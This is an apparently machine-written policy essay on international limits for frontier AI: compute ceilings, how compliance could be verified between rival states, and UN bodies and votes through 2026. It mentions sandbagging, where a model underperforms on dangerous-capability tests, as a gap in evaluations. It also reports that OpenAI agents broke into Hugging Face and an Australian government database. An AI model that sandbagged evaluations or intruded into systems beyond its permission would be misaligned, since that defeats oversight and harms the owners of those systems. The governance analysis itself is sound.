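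An AI treaty with fixed lists would run into the same difficulty sooner. China calls itself a developing country, and a treaty that exempted it on that ground would leave out one of the two states that matter most. Letting each country choose its own limit, as under the Paris Agreement, would be too weak. If one country emits more carbon than it promised, the harm is roughly proportional to the excess, but a single laboratory that builds an uncontrollable system could undo everyone else's restraint.

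The ceiling should therefore be the same everywhere, but the other duties should vary, perhaps according to how quickly a state's chips could exceed the ceiling. States able to do so within 100 days would license their laboratories, admit inspectors and pay most of the costs, while the rest would only register their large clusters. Today, a state with about 29,000 H100s would be in the stricter group. The country with 20,000 would be just outside it until the ceiling fell by about a third. Governments would not have to argue about whether they were developed or developing, although small states might still face expensive duties after a few years.

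### Binding the leaders first

Governments can also give weaker states more time. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, developing countries got an extra ten years to meet the controls, and a fund later helped them pay for compliance. This worked partly because they used little of the chemicals at first. With AI, letting states stay above the ceiling for an extra ten years would be too dangerous if the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls by even a factor of three each year.

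To bind the leaders in AI first, a limit would have to require them to prove their compliance before it applied to anyone else. The United States and China could open their laboratories to inspection, stop at the ceiling, and retire or share any larger models. This would reverse the order of the NPT. The leaders would object that other countries could catch up in the meantime. That objection is weak if the interval is a year and the other countries have few chips. But China is only about half a year behind the United States, so those two would have to move together.

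*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes nearly the opposite order. States outside its Secure Chips Agreement would have less access to the most advanced chips. This would give them a strong reason to join, but the proposal starts from the American export controls of 2022, which China regards as the main injustice. The agreement would be more acceptable if the supplying states accepted the limits on their own laboratories before restricting anyone's access to chips.

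### A ban that leaves no one ahead

The fairest limit in form is a ban that applies to every state. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires every party to destroy its chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in 2023. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts this convention and the NPT as the strongest precedents for AI. But equal bans can fail. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining the treaty banning them, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone.

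Some states already had nuclear weapons and relied on them for their security when the NPT was agreed. Scher and colleagues point out that their treaty is meant to prevent a threat from ever existing, whereas the NPT contains one that already exists. If no state has superintelligence, a ban doesn't require any state to give it up, and the treaty need not recognise five privileged owners the way the NPT does.

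That chance could disappear once one state has trained such a system, because others would have to believe that it had deleted every copy, which Barnett considers prohibitively difficult to verify. Like the states that signed the NPT, they would then have to choose between accepting another country's privilege and trying to match it.

A ban that applied equally to all states would still leave them unequal. American and Chinese companies would keep the most capable models under the limit, and Kenya would still be renting them. A common ban is fairest when it covers only systems more capable than any that exist, because a lower limit, such as the one in Scher and colleagues' treaty, also prevents newcomers from matching the leaders.

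### What would settle the question

The best remedy depends partly on how fast the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls, which researchers could measure much better than they do now. Frontier companies could confidentially give an independent team the training compute and test results of their old and new models. The team could also repeat the efficiency experiments at 10²¹ or 10²² operations instead of stopping at 10¹⁸.

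Differentiated duties would be easier to justify if the compute needed to train a given model fell slowly. If it fell by a factor of 2.1 a year, a country with 1,000 H100s would need about four and a half years before it could train the equivalent of today's 10²⁶-operation model in 100 days, so it could safely have lighter duties for most of that time. If it fell by a factor of six a year, the country would reach that point in less than two years, which is barely enough time to ratify a treaty.

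If the larger experiments confirmed that most gains in efficiency depend on scale, that would strengthen the case for limiting the leaders first, because stopping their largest training runs would slow everyone. But if small developers kept making rapid progress with better data and the outputs of existing models, limiting only the leaders would achieve much less.

The case for a common ban depends on whether researchers can identify the forbidden system before anyone builds it, which would require a test that gives a warning earlier in training. It also depends on evidence that less capable models can provide most of the benefits in medicine and science. If the dangerous abilities could not be separated from the useful ones, every state would have to give up something valuable, and poorer states would have the strongest claim to compensation.

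Better measurements could show how much depends on the choice among the three divisions of the 100 units, but not which division is just. A ceiling that only forbids systems nobody has would leave little to divide, but one low enough to restrict ordinary national laboratories would make the division the main subject of the negotiations.

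## Can compliance be checked without giving up sovereignty?

A government that holds its laboratories to a ceiling will want to know that its rivals are doing the same. To check, it would have to inspect buildings where companies keep their most valuable models and armies may be doing secret work. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this a trade-off between transparency and security, because a state that reveals enough to prove its compliance believes this makes it less safe. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the study, describes the ideal check as one that proves compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure.

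### What needs checking

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of an earlier study lists three things to check: where AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do. In the invented case, the inspectorate would have to know that the country has 20,000 H100s and that those chips are training one large model rather than running dozens of small ones. If the licence depended on a safety test, the inspectorate would also have to know that the hospitals are using the model that passed.

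Most proposals for checking compliance start with the chips used to develop AI. The United Nations scientific brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives two of the reasons: frontier developers cannot do without chips, and large-scale development is detectable. Data and ideas for better algorithms are harder to track because people can email them across borders.

The table lists methods roughly from least to most intrusive. It draws mainly on Harack and colleagues and two other reviews. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is a working paper from the American research organisation RAND. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is the MIRI study behind the summary.

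| Method | What the state reveals | What it can keep secret | Readiness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | Its large data centres and their main uses | Models, code and data | Ready | Staff time |
| Satellite and power data | Sites and electricity use | What the chips compute | Ready for large sites | Images and analysts |
| Chip registry | The owner and address of each chip | What the chips compute | Feasible for new chips, patchy for old ones | Records and spot checks |
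| On-site inspection | Buildings, hardware and samples of work | Models and data, if protective devices work | Ready for counting chips, years away for checking their use | Inspectors, sensors and secure computers |
| Mechanisms in chips | Location, or a signed record of the work | The content of the work, in principle | Location shown in demonstrations, the rest insecure | Low for location, very high for new chips |
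| Interviews and whistleblowing | Private access to employees | Matters outside the agreed questions | Ready, but of uncertain reliability | Staff, rewards and protection |

### Checks from outside

Any system would begin with each state's own declaration, which is worth little alone because a government that cheats will leave out the important facts. Cryptography can at least reveal whether records have been changed since they were declared. A laboratory runs its training records through a formula that produces a short code, and gives inspectors only the code, which cannot be used to reconstruct the records. If the inspectors ask for the records a year later, they apply the same formula. Changing even one figure would produce a different code, so a matching code proves that the records are the original ones, but not that they were accurate in the first place.

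Satellites can photograph a state's territory without its permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals and finds that satellites can detect large data centres reliably if nobody is hiding them. Smaller sites are hard to tell from ordinary buildings, and nobody can fully rule out quite large secret ones. Electricity records help, but inspectors usually need a utility's cooperation to get them, and steady power use could also come from a factory. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as only a supplement to stronger methods. However, a state that disguises a data centre needs more people to build it, and any of them might reveal it.

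A registry would follow each advanced chip from the factory to the scrapyard, and inspectors would check random samples. New chips are easier to follow than existing ones because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million existing chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15 per cent of the total to the facilities that house them. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so a treaty body with legal powers should do better. Even so, hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

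A registry would also show foreign governments where a country's computing power is, including any its army uses. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out such conflicts over sovereignty and do not work out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home. Their conclusion that governments could track new chips therefore covers only what is technically possible.

### Inside the data centre

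*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes visits in which inspectors add up a site's computing power and examine the records of large training runs. Scher and Thiergart find that many of the best technical solutions are not yet feasible, but that physical access can often replace them. This makes sovereignty harder to protect, because the methods that protect secrets best are not ready.

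Counting chips does not show how they are used. To check that, inspectors could compare the work a state declares with the work its chips could have done. The 20,000 H100s provide 480,000 chip-hours a day. Suppose power meters show that all of them are busy, and the government declares a training run that needs 300,000 of those hours and hospital services that need 100,000. The other 80,000 are unexplained. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they would allow about 1.2 × 10²³ operations a day, so a secret run would take more than two years to reach 10²⁶. Inspectors could probably accept that gap. Under the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's proposed treaty, however, a secret run of the same size could pass the limit in about nine days.

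Inspectors also need to know that the declared work is real. They could repeat random segments of the training run on chips they control and check whether the results roughly match. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fake records of work it never did, and that researchers have not finished the tests that would expose this.

The meters and the devices that sample data on network cables could be fairly simple. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install them within several months if they concentrated on it. Rivals could also make the equipment together in older factories and take some of the devices apart. But precise readings might require a device for every chip, and so millions of devices. One device per server rack would be cheaper but less exact.

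Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect verification for AI in weapons to remain limited even then.

### Managed access

Arms inspectors have long dealt with the same conflict through managed access, which lets them confirm one fact without seeing everything around it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government that admits inspectors to a sensitive site may cover equipment, log off computers, remove secret papers and limit sample analysis to whether a banned chemical is present. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance another way. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, which many states have accepted, also allows managed access at nuclear sites. Under New START, the now expired American-Russian treaty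 on nuclear arsenals, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design.

Hostile governments can evidently agree on such procedures, but the precedents have weaknesses. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, but none did in its first 25 years. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on such agencies too, especially those of the United States and China.

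An inspector can count warheads while they stay covered, but to find out whether an AI model can help make a biological weapon, somebody has to test the model itself.

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that rival states would build, guard and inspect together. One state would bring its model in encrypted form, and another would bring its test questions. The computers would run the test and release only the result. A developer who knew the questions could still train the model to pass, while secret questions might let the tester extract the developer's technology. Baker and colleagues suggest releasing only a pass or a fail, and limiting the test program's access to the model's parameters. Neither measure would catch sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

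In the one small field trial so far, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. They used confidential computing, a feature of some chips that lets several parties run an agreed program on their combined data without seeing one another's data. The trial is encouraging evidence that partners can use the method, but weak evidence that it would work between rivals, because these partners had no reason to cheat. Baker and colleagues also expect that skilled attackers could break existing versions of confidential computing.

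### Checks built into chips

The simplest check of this kind verifies roughly where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions demonstrations of such a method on H100s. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) objects that a chip's location does not show who is using it, and warns that tracking data would attract attackers.

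Engineers could build chips that sign a record of all their work, or refuse to run without a licence. This would give inspectors more exact information than any other method, but the security is poor. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high-level security certificate. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing just 4 million H100s with safer chips would cost $120 billion, at $30,000 each.

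Even a secure chip would leave a political problem, because American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips. China or Brazil, for example, would have to trust that a chip that sends information to a treaty body does not also send it to the US government. Inspecting the chip would not settle this, since Harack and colleagues say that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. The US could have the same doubts about Chinese chips, but its data centres depend far less on them.

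A domestic regulator faces less of this difficulty because the manufacturer is subject to its laws. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) therefore distinguishes between what a national regulator and a treaty body need from chips. A mechanism that works well for the US Commerce Department may be useless in an agreement with China.

### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

These doubts became public on 31 July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip the company had designed for China. Backdoors are hidden ways to access or control a system. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, but it published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the company's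 later slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A kill switch would let someone turn off a chip remotely.

The lawmakers had introduced their bill, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025. It is meant to enforce American export controls, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the responsible agency has too few resources to catch most smugglers. The bill would require a way to locate advanced chips. It would accept visits to the buildings that house the chips, sworn statements by companies, or signals from the chips, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, concluded that signals were the cheapest of these options.

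The industry has been inconsistent about whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, that tracking was feasible. Foster said they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. But the company has since said it will require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its own tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

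A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach it to the annual defence bill, which still had to pass.

The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, responds to fears of remote control by noting that the bill's text forbids reading it as requiring a kill switch. That is a fair answer about this bill, but Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require every advanced chip to verify its licence before it could connect. A foreign buyer therefore has to consider what Congress might require later, as well as what the chips do now.

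Licensing could serve a treaty if no single government controlled it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action through the chips. Even then, a state might fear that it could never leave the treaty in practice, because its chips could stop working if it withdrew. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that governments will probably prefer agreements with a plausible way out, and are more likely to break one that takes too much of their sovereignty.

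Meters and network devices that both sides have built and examined avoid most of this suspicion, so they are a better starting point for rivals than anything inside an American chip.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Large AI projects are hard to keep secret because so many people work on them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. An inspector could interview such people regularly and look for inconsistencies, and employees could report violations in confidence.

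These methods cost little and need no new technology. They also strengthen the other methods, since a state that tampers with chips or meters needs engineers who know about it. It is unclear how well they would work, because a government might use only a small, loyal team, and AI systems may soon do much of the engineering.

Inspectors conducting interviews would not need to see any code, and the parties could agree on a narrow list of questions. Even so, interviews may be the hardest method for governments to accept, because they would have to let foreign inspectors speak to their citizens in private and promise not to punish anyone who reported a violation by the state.

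The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed in May 2026, is a partial model for protecting whistleblowers. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that it would give them 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected and forbid their employers to retaliate. But it would reward people for telling the American government about breaches of American rules. A treaty would have to protect an American who told an international inspectorate about a secret American training run, and a Chinese engineer who reported a Chinese one.

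### What would settle the question

The best demonstration would be a contest between rivals. The United States and China could each put 1,000 ordinary chips in a neutral country and attach devices that both had examined. They would take turns hiding forbidden training in permitted work, while the other side tried to detect it and steal secrets from the side running the work. Trials between allies can find faults cheaply beforehand, but they cannot show how well the equipment withstands a determined opponent.

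Inspectors could miss a violation on one check and still catch it on a later one. If each weekly check had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a forbidden run, a 145-day run would have about a one-in-a-million chance of escaping all 20 checks. This assumes that the checks are independent, but a trick that defeats one may defeat them all. The contest should therefore reward people for finding such tricks. It should also measure false alarms. If inspectors watched 500 data centres and wrongly suspected 1 per cent of them each week, they would raise five false alarms a week, and governments might soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

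Research on this has received little funding. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one of the main families of devices, while the 20,000 H100s in the hypothetical case would cost about $600 million at the price they use.

A successful contest would show that rivals can check known data centres, but it would not rule out secret ones. To check for those, a willing country could let one team count its chips from sales and customs records while another counted them on site. About 8,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a year, so the two counts would have to differ by fewer chips than that. No registry is close to that standard, because at least hundreds of thousands of chips worldwide still have no known owner, and rivals would have to rely on their intelligence agencies to find hidden sites.

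## What the United Nations bodies can do

No United Nations body has inspectors who could count a country's chips or stop a training run. The UN's two AI bodies, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, study and discuss the technology. The Security Council could in principle do much more, because it can give states binding orders when it finds a threat to peace, but so far it has only held meetings on AI.

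### How the Panel and the Dialogue came about

UN members decided to create both bodies in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The Compact left their membership and duties open, and governments negotiated them in New York from January 2025. One draft, United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), stated that the Compact applied to the "non-military domain". According to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the next draft, dated 24 June, explicitly applied the same limit to the new resolution. The General Assembly adopted the final text without a vote on 26 August 2025, as resolution 79/325. United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* gives the resolution's purpose as promoting sustainable development and bridging digital divides.

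The Panel has 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Candidates answer an open call, the Secretary-General proposes a list, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may have the same nationality. Nationals of the United States and China, where nearly all frontier developers are based, can therefore hold at most four of the 40 seats.

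The Panel's main task is to write a yearly report that summarises existing research. The resolution requires this report to be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so the Panel may write that a certain kind of model helps people make biological weapons, but it may not tell states to ban such models. The Panel also has no right to demand data from companies or governments. This is a serious weakness, because the developers of the most capable models publish less and less about them.

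The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and others. Participants do not vote or negotiate a treaty, and the two co-chairs write a summary afterwards.

| Body | What it can produce | Does it bind states? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | Reports on the evidence | No | Cannot recommend policy or demand data |
| Global Dialogue | Discussion and a co-chairs' summary | No | Non-military AI only |
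| General Assembly | Resolutions and new UN bodies | Normally not | Cannot enforce what it recommends |
| Security Council | Orders, sanctions and inspections | Yes | Any of five states can block a decision |

Other UN forums handle military AI, and they have made little progress. In 2025 the United States voted against a resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one a year earlier. Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi also voted no, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In November 2026 72news, a Russian regional news site, relayed a report that states had postponed UN talks on regulating AI weapons until 2028.

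### The Panel's members and first findings

The General Assembly appointed the Panel's members from more than 2,600 candidates on 12 February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States, which had let the 2025 resolution pass without a vote, asked for a vote this time, and the list passed by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, Ukraine and Tunisia abstained, and about 70 members did not vote. Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) described the American objections as strong, but they persuaded almost no other countries, including America's allies.

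Other governments supported the Panel despite having complaints. According to the United Nations, Ukraine backed the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. China urged the Panel to treat as a "core issue" capacity-building, which means helping countries develop their own AI skills and infrastructure. Following this advice would leave the Panel less time for the risks of frontier systems.

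The members first met on 3 March and released a preliminary report on 1 July. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven subjects, including the science of AI, its economic effects, security, human rights and child safety. The Panel said that governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, warned that on the present course humanity would not get the promised benefits of AI.

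Bengio had signed calls for red lines before he joined the Panel, so his opinion was unsurprising. Governments will find the Panel's findings harder to dismiss than his own, because nearly all the governments that voted helped to appoint its members. But the absence of a guarantee is a modest finding, since it is compatible with a risk of either 0.5 or 6 per cent. In the earlier example with five states, that difference decided whether a ban made everyone better off.

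The Panel can also report on events without waiting for its yearly report. In September it published a brief that covered the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That was quick for the UN, but the incident was already public, and the Panel could not have looked inside OpenAI for undisclosed incidents.

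Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, sees a conflict in the Panel's design. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that governments need assessments that reflect political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. The UN's climate panel handles this by having governments approve each report's summary line by line, which slows the writing but makes the summary hard for governments to disown later. Governments do not approve the AI Panel's findings this way, so its members can write more freely, but governments can more easily ignore the findings.

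### The first Dialogue, in Geneva

The Dialogue met in Geneva the week after the Panel's report came out. Governments had the same disagreements there as elsewhere. China's ambassador promoted digital sovereignty, and the United States continued to oppose UN management of AI. The format did not require them to resolve these disagreements.

The co-chairs' summary was the closest the Dialogue came to a result. Such a summary reports what participants said, and no government has to agree to it. If ten speakers called for technology transfer and eight opposed it, the co-chairs could accurately report both views, but quoting only the ten would be contentious. According to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, some governments accused Russia of quoting selectively from the summary in a later draft resolution about the Dialogue. If the General Assembly had adopted those passages in a resolution,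 it would have made one side's remarks its own position.

Attendance is also a problem for poorer countries, as the African Union warned in 2024. In November 2026 Zambia complained that developing countries still had no secured funding to take part properly in the second Dialogue. A government that cannot afford to send a delegation gains little from having the same formal right to speak as the United States.

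### The Security Council in September 2026

The Center on International Cooperation notes that 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026 mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. The Security Council discussed the dangers of frontier AI that same week, on 23 September.

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under a British presidency, and a second in December 2024, under an American one, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea organised another in September 2025. The 2026 meeting, which France convened, was the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the risk of losing human control. On the day of that meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

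France argued that AI was the Council's business because it makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to get in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. A European diplomat told Reuters beforehand that the key question was whether "algorithms interacting with each other" could one day trigger a war, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*.

Bengio spoke before the governments, as did company heads Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) also quotes him as saying, "The most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone." Amodei repeated his proposal for narrow agreements and asked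 for ways to verify what states and companies are doing.

Bengio, Altman and Amodei wanted an international system for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) and Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Bengio also asked for a common definition of an incident. The UN could act on this proposal soon, because the General Assembly could recommend a definition and a reporting form without a new treaty, though companies and governments would still choose what to report.

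The American and Chinese statements differed sharply in tone. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He wanted governments to build their own expertise and institutions and to share good practice. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he also said that the speed of progress was no reason to pause.

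China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, and for a global framework with broad consensus "at an early date". He supported the UN as the main channel for this work. According to another Xinhua report in Chinese, he also repeated China's demand for a free choice of AI suppliers and said that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026) also quotes him as saying that exclusive technological groups turn technology into a political tool.

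China was more willing than the United States to let the UN write common rules. But the news reports of the two speeches contain no request that the Council use its power to give orders, and both governments would leave control over laboratories with states. Russia's deputy ambassador was the most explicit about this, saying that each state should decide on its own controls and that international dialogue should rest on consensus.

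### What the Council could impose

The Security Council gets its power to give orders from Chapter VII of the UN Charter. It can order sanctions, such as a ban on selling chips to a country, and can authorise force as a last resort. After the Gulf War of 1991, it ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and sent inspectors to check. It could legally do the same with an AI laboratory.

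A Security Council decision needs the votes of nine of the 15 members, and none of the five permanent members may vote against it. An abstention does not count as a veto. Suppose the middle-income country with 20,000 chips refuses to stop its training run on the 100th day, and 14 members want to order it to stop. The order fails if the fifteenth is a permanent member, such as Russia or France, that vetoes it to protect a close partner. The country's own size and legal position make no difference. If the laboratory were in California or Hangzhou, the United States or China could veto the order directly.

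The Security Council is more likely to adopt a general rule than an order against one state. In 2004 it unanimously adopted resolution 1540, which requires every state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other private groups. The five permanent members could accept it because it did not restrict their own arsenals. A similar resolution could require every state to stop companies from releasing AI models that give serious help with biological weapons. It would bind the United States and China too, although each would apply it to its own companies. Resolution 1540 has a committee that collects reports from governments, but no inspectors, and an AI version would probably have no more than that.

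The veto also affects how long any checks would last. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and the panel had to stop its work. If the Council created an AI inspectorate for a fixed term, any permanent member could end it by vetoing its renewal. If the mandate had no end date, any permanent member could instead prevent the Council from lifting it. Sanctions on Iraq lasted from 1990 to 2003 partly for this reason.

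The Council has found one way to weaken the veto in advance. When it endorsed the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2015, it provided that the old sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could then help restore the sanctions but not block their return. France, Britain and Germany used the procedure in 2025, though Russia and China denied that it was valid. The United States and China could accept a similar procedure for AI, but each would have to do so knowing that it might one day apply to its own laboratories.

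The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, adds that the Security Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945 and that AI changes faster than diplomats can agree. Reforming the membership would make the Council more representative, but it would not make orders against the leading AI states more likely unless it also restricted the veto. Either change would require an amendment to the Charter, which any of the five permanent members can block.

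### The November vote

On 24 November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions and in which every member has a vote, approved a Russian draft resolution on support for the Panel and the Dialogue by 79 votes to 57. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft.

The draft has 13 paragraphs and leaves out military AI. According to RAPSI, it affirms the UN's central role in discussions of AI and calls for technology transfer, protection for cultural and linguistic diversity, and stronger "digital sovereignty". The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that it also calls on states to respect human rights throughout the life of an AI system. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, adds that the draft opposes control of AI by a small group of countries and companies.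 Most of this is close to what China and the BRICS leaders had already asked for, and none of it would limit what a laboratory may build.

| Vote | Governments include | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | Russia, China, India, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Qatar, Mexico | Developing countries need a real part in making AI and its rules (Cuba's argument) |
| Against | United States, United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Norway, Switzerland, Paraguay | Favoured technologies, poor procedure, lack of consensus |
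| Abstained | Zambia | No secured funds for poorer countries to attend the next Dialogue |

The opponents gave different reasons, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on the UN's press release. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. It probably meant open-source AI, since Russia acknowledged that some governments had objected to the attention the draft gave it. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the draft departed from an earlier commitment. It also called the draft an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before that process had properly begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.

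Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, answered that his delegation had removed the most disputed passages and did not want to split the consensus. He accused opponents of using pretexts to avoid commitments to help developing countries. He may be partly right, because rich states have resisted binding duties to transfer technology since the 1970s. But opponents were not the only ones to raise the procedural complaint. Mexico voted for the draft and still asked states to respect the mandates that the General Assembly had already given the two bodies. Russia had also told the Security Council in September that dialogue on AI must rest on consensus, yet two months later it put its own text to a vote without consensus.

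Reports also differ on how many states abstained. The Russian news site Nakanune, citing the state agency TASS, gives 42, as do the other Russian reports, while EconoTimes gives 47, citing the UN. The higher number may be a mistake, because EconoTimes also gives 47 abstentions for a draft on international trade that the committee approved at the same time. The 2024 trade draft also had 47, according to the United Nations' *Second Committee Approves 15 Resolutions, Including on Achieving Gender Equality*.

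The difference does not affect the outcome, because abstentions do not count towards the majority, but it matters to Chumakov's claim that most delegations rejected the opponents' arguments. Even with 42 abstentions, only 79 of the participating governments supported the draft, while 99 did not.

The committee decides by a simple majority on all subjects, but in the full General Assembly the Charter requires a two-thirds majority for recommendations on peace and security. If the same 136 states voted for or against such a recommendation there, it would need 91 votes. A resolution asking states to limit dangerous AI for the sake of international security would therefore need broader support than the Russian draft had.

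The full General Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

### Has the consensus broken?

In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote. The United States led the first, in March, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and more than 120 states co-sponsored it, including China. China led the second, in July, and the United States co-sponsored that one. Since then the results have looked very different:

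| Date | Subject | Who proposed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Safe and trustworthy AI | United States | No vote |
| July 2024 | Help for poorer states with AI | China | No vote |
| August 2025 | Creation of the Panel and Dialogue | Negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica | No vote |
| November 2025 | Digital technology for development | A vice-chair of the Second Committee | 174 to 2 |
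| February 2026 | The Panel's members | UN Secretary-General | 117 to 2 |
| November 2026 | Support for the Panel and Dialogue | Russia | 79 to 57 |

The United States had begun to leave the consensus before Russia proposed anything. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025) gives the figures for November 2025, which concern a text that the committee had approved without a vote a year earlier. The change went well beyond AI. In November 2026 the Second Committee decided 12 of its 13 texts by recorded vote, and the United States opposed one on sand and dust storms because it mentioned meetings in Tehran.

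The other change happened only in November 2026, when dozens of governments that had supported the Panel in February voted against a text about it. Russia's sponsorship is an obvious explanation. Many European governments have opposed Russian initiatives at the UN since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and having North Korea and Belarus as co-sponsors probably added to the opposition. But the content and procedure had also changed. In 2024 China persuaded Australia, Austria and Belgium to co-sponsor its resolution, as a United Nations library record shows. That text encouraged technology transfer only on terms that both sides accept, and it did not mention digital sovereignty. Zambia, an original sponsor of the 2024 resolution, abstained on the Russian draft.

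The 2024 agreement was also limited to general aims. When the UN adopted China's resolution, Fu called on Washington to drop its planned restrictions on investment in Chinese AI, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. The two governments could sponsor each other's texts because neither text dealt with the restrictions they were arguing about. That consensus has since broken, and the UN has never had one on which countries may restrict other countries' AI.

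### What would settle the question

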